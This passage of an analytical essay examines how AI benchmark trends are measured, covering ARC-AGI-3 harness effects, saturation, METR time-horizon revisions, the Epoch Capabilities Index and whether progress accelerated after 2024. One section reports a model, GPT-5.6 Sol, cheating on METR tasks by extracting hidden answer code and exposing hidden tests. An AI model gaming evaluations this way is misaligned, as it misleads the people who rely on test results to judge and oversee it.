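Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve all of. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported a score of 0.50% for the best frontier model when the test came out in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. The monthly gain in percentage points more than tripled from the first interval to the second, but in logits it was about one a month in both. Three results from three models can't establish a rate, and the first score is so close to zero that a small error in it would noticeably change the logit gain.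 Still, the apparent acceleration is about what steady progress through the middle of an S-curve would produce.

On the same day in September, Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and the 99.9% came from one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Whether scores on the test can still rise much depends on the harness, and a line joining a score from one harness to a score from the other would show a jump that didn't come from a new model.

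For a wider sample, Akhtar and colleagues compared the top five models on each of their 60 benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test allows. They calculated:

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The index is near 1 when the differences between the top models' scores are within the noise. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the benchmarks and at least 0.9 for 14.

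Those counts depend heavily on how the noise is measured. The researchers used the square root of the number of questions as the effective sample size, so that a few huge benchmarks would not dominate. On a test with 400 questions and top scores of 90% and 88%, this gives an index of 0.96, which the researchers class as very high saturation. Using all 400 questions gives 0.44, which is moderate. When the researchers used the full question count for every benchmark, the ranking barely changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated.

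Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. The link with age was weak in the raw figures. Of benchmarks under two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, and that difference could be chance. Keeping the test questions private did not seem to help, though the sample contained only four private benchmarks. Expert-written tests lasted better, and the researchers gave ARC-AGI as an unsaturated example. By July 2026, however, ARC Prize had verified scores on the first version of ARC-AGI of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Claude Opus 5.

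### Why a time horizon also runs out of room

A test's ceiling also limits METR's method. The formula allows any value for the horizon h, the task length at which a model fails half the time, but finding h requires tasks that the model fails.

In an item response model, p(1 − p) also determines how much an attempt at a task reveals about ability. A task that a model solves 98% of the time provides about a thirteenth as much information as one it solves half the time. Once a model can do nearly everything in the suite, hundreds of easy successes confirm that its horizon is long but barely help estimate its length.

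When METR (2026) introduced TH1.1 in January 2026, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

Five tasks are too few to measure a long horizon precisely. Under METR's formula, with a slope β of 0.86 (in natural logarithms, or 0.6 per doubling of task length), a model with a 16-hour horizon should solve half of all 16-hour tasks, and a model with a 64-hour horizon should solve 77%. Over five tasks, the difference is little more than one success. METR runs each task six times, but repeated attempts at the same task usually have the same result, so the extra runs add little information.

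This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12. It extends much further above the estimate than below it because the model's many successes rule out a short horizon, while its failures are too few to rule out a long one. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the estimate, which he then remembered as 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. The 5-to-66-hour interval is probably still too narrow, since ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens METR's intervals by 14%.

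Claude Mythos Preview followed in May 2026, with an estimate of "at least 16 hours" and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, which fits entirely inside the interval for Opus 4.6. Mythos may well be the better model, and because both attempted the same tasks, METR can compare them more precisely than the overlap suggests. But the chart can't show how much better Mythos is. When METR added the point, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

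Marcus is right that there is headroom at an 80% success rate, because the 80% horizon is shorter and METR has more tasks of that length. But the headroom is temporary. If the 80% horizon is a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon, it reaches 16 hours when the 50% horizon reaches 64 to 96 hours, roughly two to two and a half doublings after the 50% horizon reached 16 hours.

Long tasks are scarce partly because human testers have to do them. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so one successful attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do such a task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that TH2, the suite Kinniment and colleagues used for the November 2026 update, adds tasks that would take people far longer.

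### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Because so few tasks at the top are informative, decisions about individual attempts matter a lot. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on its standard agent software (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it put code in its intermediate submissions that exposed details of the hidden tests.

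METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. It also calculated what would happen if it threw those attempts out or counted them as successes:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that provide most of the information. The scoring rule alone can move the estimate from 11.3 hours to 270, which is about 4.6 doublings, or 20 months of progress at the 131-day doubling time that METR estimated for TH1.1.

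A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its ability. Counting it as a failure may understate its ability, since the model might have succeeded without cheating. METR also thinks that prompts and the wording of task instructions affect how often models cheat. If so, the horizon partly reflects the prompts and instructions too.

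METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That seems a reasonable way to assess a model when the measurement fails. But it would be circular to plot Sol at 11.3 hours because that value looks plausible given the trend, and then cite the point as confirmation of the trend.

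### Apparent stalls and apparent leaps

On a percentage chart, a ceiling makes progress look slower than it is. MMLU scores stopped rising, and in the year to April 2026 AI companies stopped reporting them. Meanwhile, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7%. Anyone who took the MMLU plateau for a slowdown could have checked scores on a test where models still had room to improve.

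A plateau below the ceiling is harder to interpret. Akhtar and colleagues call a test stagnated, not saturated, if the top models score close together but still far from the highest possible score. The models may have stopped improving at that kind of task, or the test may be too noisy to separate them. A new training method can spread the scores out again, so even a real stall on one test is weak evidence that the stall will last.

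An unstable estimate at the top of a time-horizon chart can look like a leap. Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier, and Lee thinks the result did a lot to create the impression that AI was accelerating. He also says nobody can tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. Becker's 8 hours would be a modest increase over GPT-5.2's roughly six hours, while his 20 hours would be more than triple.

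One bad point tilts a trend line more when the line is fitted to fewer points. Suppose ten frontier models come out three months apart and their horizons double every 131 days. If the newest horizon is measured at twice its true value, a line through all ten models gives a doubling time about 7% too short, and a line through the last four gives one about 30% too short. People looking for a recent acceleration tend to fit only the latest models, and METR can measure the newest of these least well.

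A horizon chart can also show a false slowdown near the test's ceiling. Mythos's horizon of "at least 16 hours" is a lower bound, and if someone plots it at exactly 16 and then adds stronger models at the same value, the line goes flat. Nguyen and Fithian note that the original series of updates ended with Mythos, and METR's tracker later listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models with no horizon. METR says it publishes a figure for a public model only once it has an estimate it is confident in. A gap on the right of the chart could therefore mean that no model beat the record, or that the test suite could no longer measure the models that did.

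## How replacing or extending a test changes the measured trend

Once a test becomes too easy for the best models, researchers have to add harder tasks or build a new test. The later points on the chart then come from a different test than the earlier ones, and some of the slope may be due to the change. METR has revised its time-horizon suite twice, and it published enough data on the first revision to trace which points moved and how that changed the trend line.

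### From TH1 to TH1.1

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its original 170 and dropped 15, for a total of 228. It also changed the description, the human time or both for 53 of the tasks it kept. Some descriptions had been confusing, some scoring had contained errors, and some tasks had let models get credit without doing the work. Only 102 tasks, fewer than half of the new suite, stayed the same.

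METR re-measured 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. Re-measuring GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the agent software, so METR kept their old values and joined them to the new ones for the trend since 2019.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 |
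|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (joined series) | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold | 17-fold |

METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under TH1.1, which slightly understates the change. A doubling time of 131 days instead of 165 means 26% more doublings a year, which compound to a yearly growth factor about 50% larger.

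METR's old suite already gave a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024. The post *METR Time Horizons* treated the update as news that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling time of 110 days, nearly the same as the old estimate. Whether progress really sped up in 2024 is a separate question from how the new tasks changed the estimate.

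### Which points moved

The new suite lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. The table shows the six frontier models in METR's comparison with values on both suites. Its last column comes from a regression line fitted to these six alone.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change | Share of the steepening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% | 33% |
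| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% | 1% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% | 5% |

The six-model line has a doubling time of 172 days with the old values and 137 with the new ones, close to METR's 165 and 131. The shares follow from how least squares works. If point i moves by δᵢ on the logarithmic scale, the slope changes by:

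Σ δᵢ(xᵢ − x̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is a model's release date and x̄ is the average date. Each shift affects the slope in proportion to its distance from the average date. Lowering the earliest points and raising the latest ones both make the line steeper.

Nearly three quarters of the apparent speedup came from METR lowering its estimates for the two 2023 versions of GPT-4. About a quarter came from higher estimates for the models of 2025. Revising only the two GPT-4 estimates would have cut the doubling time from 172 days to 145, while revising only the four later models would have cut it to 161.

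Both horizon estimates for the November GPT-4 also fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for models. In this range, a small change in how many tasks GPT-4 solves can move its horizon a long way. The 95% intervals for the two estimates, 4.0 to 16.1 minutes and 1.6 to 7.5 minutes, overlap.

The unchanged trend since 2019 is weak evidence that the revision was harmless. The three oldest points have the same values in both fits, and they are so much earlier than the rest that they keep the slope from changing much. With them included, GPT-4 falls near the middle of the date range, where lowering its value has almost no effect on the slope. METR found that the joined series was slightly less straight than the old one.

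### Why the same models got different horizons

Adding longer tasks should not by itself change a model's horizon, because the formula already accounts for task length. The horizon changes when the new tasks are easier or harder for models than old tasks that take humans the same time. METR thinks this is probably what happened. It had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, and it believes the new ones come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It considers the new suite an improvement that justifies the change in what the number measures.

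The new doubling time of 131 days lies just inside the old suite's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is weak evidence that the two suites agree. The interval describes how far the estimate might move if METR drew an entirely new set of tasks, whereas TH1.1 kept 155 of the old tasks, 53 of them edited. Estimates from suites that share so many tasks should differ by less than the interval allows.

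METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizons in both systems. METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes in horizons. It did not cause GPT-4's fall from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, because METR had run the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks in Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew it.

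The revision made the newest estimates more precise. The top of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1, and on only 5 of the 31 in TH1.1. These long tasks matter most for new models, and their lengths are now more often estimated than measured.

### An error that stretched the scale

Two months later, METR changed its numbers again without changing the tasks. On 3 March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its fitting software, which it explained in a note later that month. The software was supposed to choose the horizon h and slope β that made a model's results most probable, but it also subtracted a penalty proportional to β². Such penalties, known as regularisation, are a common way to discourage extreme fits. METR explains that this one made every success curve a little too shallow.

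A shallower curve raises the time horizons of strong models and lowers those of weak ones. Suppose the data clearly show that a strong model solves 80% of two-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is 8 hours if the curve's slope, β, is 1, and 10 hours if β is 0.86. Suppose they also show that a weak model solves 20% of half-hour tasks. Its horizon is 7.5 minutes with the steeper curve and 6 minutes with the shallower one. The shallower curve therefore widens the gap between the models from 6 doublings to 6.6, which steepens any trend line drawn through them.

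Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. Opus 4.5's horizon had risen from 289 minutes on TH1 to 320 on TH1.1, and METR later reported it as 293.

### How solving more tasks can lower the horizon

The same note shows that improving a model's results can lower its measured horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take people only a few minutes. When METR edited its record to show success on every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

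Failures on very short tasks can change a model's measured time horizon because of the curve METR fits. METR's formula gives a strong model almost no chance of failing such a task, and the fitting process heavily penalizes curves that make an observed result very unlikely. When Opus 4.6 fails a one-minute task, the whole fitted curve therefore becomes flatter. At a 12-hour horizon, the chance of failing that task is about 2% with a slope of 0.6, but a small fraction of 1% with a slope nearer 1. The flatter curve also reaches 50% at a longer task length. Once METR removed these failures, the curve could steepen, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

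METR tried other ways of drawing the curve, including thicker tails, a small fixed chance of failure on any task, and splines with no set formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR compared the curves by fitting each one without one family of related tasks, then predicting the results on that family. The original formula with a single slope shared by every model, one of the simplest options, predicted best.

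That result affects the trend as well as single points. When all models share one slope, the 50% and 80% trend lines are exactly parallel, so some of the apparent widening of the gap between them on METR's chart may be noise in the slopes estimated for individual models.

### Noise in the human times

The formula treats each task's human time as exact. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. The tasks listed as longest tend to include those whose times were too high by chance, so most of them are probably shorter than listed. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models, the only ones those tasks help to measure.

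METR tried two corrections. Capping every task at 8 hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. METR also added extra noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no noise. This suggested a reduction of about 30% for frontier models, though METR could not rule out anything from zero to 60%.

Accounting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect. METR averages only the successful attempts, but people who fail have often found the task harder than its listed time implies. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The two corrections may roughly cancel, but nobody has combined them in one analysis. Both affect the height of the trend line more than its slope.

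### What six tasks can do

The METR researcher who wrote the March note thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these analytical choices. It often shifts the estimate by a factor of two in either direction, and METR's published intervals already include this uncertainty. A comparison of public and private tasks shows that even a small change in the tasks can affect the result.

About 15% of the suite is public, so a developer could in principle have trained a model on those tasks. When METR left them out, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. That drop is about three quarters of a doubling, or three months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

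Opus 4.5 had room to improve on only six public tasks, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did better on five of them. Four were machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. On one of these, Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On another, the success rate rose from 25% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other problems that, like these, involve optimising a program, so METR suspects the scores are legitimate. The horizon depends heavily on whether a few tasks happen to suit the model.

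METR's weighting partly limits the effect of adding many similar tasks. METR's roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families, and each task's weight is 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones. But adding a task to a family lowers the weight of the other tasks in it, so a revision can change how much a task counts even if the task itself stays the same.

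### The November 2026 suite

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's second major revision, with the TH2 suite. They write in the post's title that the capabilities they measure "are getting harder to measure". They model a second index, MCI, alongside the time horizon. A second index can help show whether a change of suite caused a bend in the trend line, as long as the two don't depend on the same few tasks.

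TH2 has more open-ended tasks as well as longer ones. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, the main finding is that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, while models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. The same article says that METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is about what METR got from TH1.1 for models since 2023, which suggests that people can easily misremember a revised slope as the original one.

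The models did badly on two of the judgement tasks. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations, was not surprised that models struggle with open-ended work.

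A result of zero useful evaluations is hard to place on a trend chart because models could improve a great deal before one produced its first useful design. But the result is relevant to what the longer series measures. Reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and such tasks are also convenient to put in a test. Naam argues that benchmarks built this way favour clear-cut problems over messy ones. If so, extending a suite with longer tasks of the same kind would preserve both the trend's slope and this bias.

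Even a suite with good tasks can distort the slope if it covers only part of the series. If METR had measured GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 on a new suite that gave every model a 50% longer horizon, the doubling time for the six models above would be 128 days instead of 137, with no change in the models themselves. METR can detect such an offset only by running some of the same models on both suites, and fewer of these are available as developers withdraw old models.

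### Putting separate tests on one scale

Unlike METR's measurements, most tests don't share a common unit. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the result as a chart full of short, unconnected lines. Someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have guessed the 2015 scores, but had no way to know that reading-comprehension scores would rise quickly after 2016.

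METR labeled each task with the time it takes a human, which puts easy and hard collections on the same axis even if no model attempts both. This assumes that human time means the same thing in every collection. The flat stretch Fithian found shows that the assumption can fail even within a single suite. He recommends publishing the horizons together with plots that check this assumption, particularly as suites grow to include longer tasks.

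The Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. A model connects two benchmarks only if its scores on both are well away from 0% and 100%, because, as Ho and colleagues point out, scores at either extreme don't distinguish between models.

A small example shows how the link works. Call the models A, B and E, and suppose an old test has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. A scores 73% on it and B scores 88%, so Epoch's formula, score = σ(α(C − D)), gives them capabilities of 1 and 2. Both then take a harder test and score 12% and 27%. The formula turns these scores into two equations:

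α(1 − D) = −2 and α(2 − D) = −1

The solution is α = 1 and D = 3. If the newer model E scores 73% on the hard test, its capability is 4, even though it never took the old test.

If B were the only link, there would be one equation for two unknowns, the hard test's discrimination and its difficulty. Values of 1 and 3 would satisfy it, but so would 0.5 and 4, or 2 and 2.5. Those would put E at 4, 6 or 3, so the gain from B to E could be anywhere from 1 to 4 units. Joining tests this way requires at least two linking models of clearly different ability, and more if the scores are noisy. If A had scored 10% on the hard test instead of 12%, E's estimated lead over B would have been about a sixth smaller.

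Models can be compared on one scale even if none of them has taken every test. A chain of overlapping tests can connect an early model to a recent one, though errors can build up along the chain. Ho and colleagues had scores for only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, or roughly seven per model. Fitting all the scores together lets errors in one link partly offset errors in another.

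### What a join assumes about each test

The calculation also assumes that each test's difficulty and discrimination stay fixed. If questions leak into training data, the test becomes easier for later models, and the leak may appear in the fit as a gain in ability. A corrected version of a test, such as FrontierMath's second edition, has a different difficulty level, so it should enter the fit as a new benchmark.

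The assumed shape of the curve can also distort the trend. The formula assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%, but few real tests have that full range. Suppose 7% of the questions on the old test above have wrong answer keys and nobody knows. A and B now score 68% and 82% instead of 73% and 88%, and the formula puts them 0.76 units apart instead of 1. The hard test has no faults, but its scale depends on that distance, so its discrimination comes out as 1.32 and the measured gain from B to E shrinks by a quarter, from 2 units to 1.5.

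Random guessing on an old multiple-choice test also squeezes weak models' scores together. A leak that helps B more than A does the opposite, pushing their scores too far apart and exaggerating later gains. Each effect on the published index is larger when fewer other tests link the same models. Links are usually fewest at the frontier, because the newest models have often taken only the newest tests.

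### Converting one index into another

When METR has not measured a model, some forecasters estimate its horizon from its score on a capability index such as the ECI, based on how the two measures relate in models that have both. Naam reports that each doubling of the 80% horizon in METR's sample corresponded to a rise of about five ECI points. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

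Conversions of this kind extrapolate beyond the tasks used to establish the relation, since METR's earlier suites contained no tasks longer than 30 hours. Naam compared the converted figures with success rates on real work inside AI companies, and found an 80% horizon of around 9 minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The converted figures were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

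Much of that gap may come from differences in the human baselines. Company researchers presumably judge a task's length by how long it would take someone who knows the project. Adjusting for the 5-to-18-fold gap between METR's contractors and its maintainers leaves a factor of roughly 2 to 8, which would have to come from the conversion, the messiness of real work, or Naam's adjustments.

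## The faster slope since 2024: a change in progress or in measurement

METR's time horizons and the ECI have both risen faster since 2024 than they did before. The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The Effective Altruism Forum essay on the vertical axis suggests that a change in the tests could also have produced the faster rise. Both explanations apply only if the slope really changed, which is hard to establish from so few frontier models.

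### One line or two

Two line segments always fit a set of points at least as well as one, because they are free to bend. What matters is whether they fit better by more than that freedom would produce by chance. A common way to decide is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of their squared vertical distances from the line, and k is the number of parameters in the fit. A lower score is better. A closer fit lowers the first term, and each extra parameter raises the second. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) works the same way but adds 2 per parameter instead of ln n, so its penalty for extra parameters is smaller when there are eight or more points.

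Epoch AI ran this test on the ECI scores of 17 frontier models released from December 2021 to December 2025. A single line has two parameters, while the bent line has four: a starting level, two slopes and the date where the segments meet. With 17 points, the two extra parameters add 5.7 to the BIC, so the bent line has to reduce the RSS by at least 28% to get a lower BIC than the straight line. It achieved a reduction of just over 40%, and the BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch's researchers convert the difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, which is moderate evidence and means that the data are 5.7 times as probable if the line bends. The straight line already accounted for about 94% of the variation in scores.

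The calculation also overstates the support for the bent line, because the researchers chose the break date from the same data. Their software tried 5,000 candidate dates and kept the one with the smallest RSS. Neighbouring dates fit almost equally well, so the search had far fewer than 5,000 independent chances to find a pattern in noise, but more than one. The BIC counts the date as one parameter. If it counted the date as three, the straight line would have the better BIC.

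The researchers drew 2,000 random resamples of the frontier models. The bent line won in about 80% of them on the BIC and 90% on the AIC, so the result doesn't depend on one or two models. But any chance pattern in the original points carries over into every resample. To learn how often the search finds a break that isn't there, the researchers would have to run it on artificial points scattered around a straight line.

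### Where the fits put the break

The best break date was 8 April 2024. The ECI rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, 1.85 times as fast. The 90% intervals are wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

The evidence for the slow segment is weaker than for the fast one. The slow segment contains only six models, four of which came out between December 2021 and March 2022. The others are GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, from February 2024. Epoch AI warns that its scores for models released before 2023 are especially uncertain.

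Independent analysts have found a similar break date in METR's data. One ran break-finding software on the logarithm of the horizon and got March 2024 for the 50% horizon and April 2024 for the 80% horizon. This bent line had a better AIC score than a straight line or a smooth quadratic curve. Another analyst removed a random fifth of the points, refitted the line, and repeated this thousands of times. The median break date was late April 2024, but the middle 90% of dates ran from January 2023 to mid-May 2024. Epoch's own fit to METR's horizons put the break in October 2024, with a speed-up of 40%. The data show roughly when the trend changed, but they can't show which model or training method changed it.

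### A jump in level and a change in slope

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, after the end of Epoch's 90% interval for the ECI break. Reasoning models could still have caused the break, because the fit forces its two segments to meet and so can represent a change of slope but not a sudden jump in level. If reasoning models brought both, the fitted line has to steepen before their release to reach the higher points.

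A later analysis, using ECI data from 1 September 2026, avoids this problem. Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the 10 non-reasoning models and 13 reasoning models that set records within their own group. The non-reasoning line rose 6 points a year and the reasoning line 14. On the day o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace. Extended backwards, the lines cross in early February 2024. A fit that makes its segments meet could therefore date a change that happened in September 2024 several months too early.

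In a forecast, a jump brings every later milestone forward by the same amount of time, while a steeper slope brings distant milestones forward by more than near ones. By June 2026 the reasoning line was about 18 points above the extended non-reasoning line, and only about a quarter of that gap came from the jump.

However, non-reasoning models also began improving faster, which suggests that reasoning training doesn't explain the whole change. In Epoch's table, the best non-reasoning score rose only from 126.2 to 126.5 in the year after GPT-4. It then rose from 127.6 in April 2024 to 137.6 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. The slope of 6 points a year averages these two periods.

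Two things could reconcile this with the usual explanation. GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and if the true value is near the bottom of that range, the year that looks flat was one of ordinary growth. The term "reasoning model" is also imprecise, because it covers several changes that developers made within a few months but not all at once. They began to use more reinforcement learning, use more computation on each answer and have models write out their reasoning. Some observers suspected that Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, because it was unusually good at software engineering for a model that did not reason at length.

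### Eight curves on four measures

The ECI break test compared a bent line only with a straight one, so a smooth curve that steepens gradually might have beaten both. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, compared eight curves on four measures:

- the ECI, including one result for GPT-3.5 from 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on TH1.1
- a mathematics index, which combines results on individual questions from school-competition problems up to FrontierMath
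- an index from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems

The researchers built the last two indices with item response models. They scaled the mathematics index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as on the ECI. They first corrected the WeirdML scores for guessing and for questions on which a perfect score is impossible.

| Curve | Formula for the measure y at time t |
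|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two that meet at a break, as the BIC decides |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

In METR's data, y is the logarithm of the time horizon, so the single line means the horizon grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means its doubling time keeps shrinking.

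The researchers compared the curves using expanding-window validation, which tests how well each curve predicts later models. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its error on those released in the next six months. They then added one model to the fitting data, predicted again, and continued to the end of the series. This method needs no explicit penalty for extra parameters, because a curve that has fitted noise will usually predict badly. The researchers measured errors over several time spans, but had chosen six months as the main one beforehand.

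Frequent releases can make progress look faster, so the team prepared four versions of the data. One used only models that set a record, and another used every main numbered release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave the frontier a value for every day, one by holding the last record until a new one was set and the other by interpolating between records. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

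Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. The reasoning line started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several other steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI is confident that progress on these three measures sped up but cannot give a precise rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration.

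The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models relies on hindsight. Nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models in early 2024, and when the researchers chose the categories, they already knew that reasoning models had done well. The validation shows that the split describes the period well, which is easier than forecasting it.

The result for WeirdML is hard to interpret. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break in the trend could go undetected.

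The researchers caution that the three positive results come mostly from programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which suits reinforcement learning, and AI companies have worked hard to improve at them. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much, or at all.

### The case that the tests changed

The Effective Altruism Forum essay accepts that both charts bend but questions whether they are independent evidence. It points out that reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If the ECI came to depend more on tests of what the new models do best, it would have exaggerated their gains.

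The author looked for signs of this in the benchmarks' discrimination. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply on average as older ones. The ratio is about 2 without the penalty that Epoch's software uses to keep the estimates from becoming extreme.

Higher discrimination doesn't inflate the ECI by itself, because under the formula the same rise in score implies a smaller gain in capability on a steeper benchmark. The argument is that a tilt would produce both larger gains for new models and sharper discrimination in new tests. But harder multi-step tests should discriminate sharply even without a tilt, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. The ratio of 1.5 is therefore compatible with the measurement explanation but doesn't favour it much.

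METR's suite may have a different fault. Its shortest tasks, the 1-to-30-second actions written for old models, make up roughly the first 25% of the total score. Most of the rest comes from HCAST, a collection of longer software tasks. The author found that scores climb faster after a model passes about 25%, where the two collections meet. If an HCAST task is a chain of small actions, it will separate models more sharply than a single action does. The chart would then bend upwards as models moved from the short tasks to HCAST, even if capability grew at a constant rate.

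This account would also explain why Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell when METR removed the model's failures on short tasks. Without those failures, the fitted curve would no longer have been a compromise between the two collections.

The essay interprets Epoch's other two measures in the same way. WeirdML, a single benchmark with relatively low discrimination, shows no bend, but this doesn't help choose between the two explanations because both predict a straight line there. In the mathematics index, only one component predates 2024, and its discrimination is 30% to 40% lower than that of the rest. The bend in that index looks smaller than the one in the ECI, as expected if a smaller change in the tests produces a smaller distortion, though the author admits they may be seeing what they want to see.

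### Checking the dates

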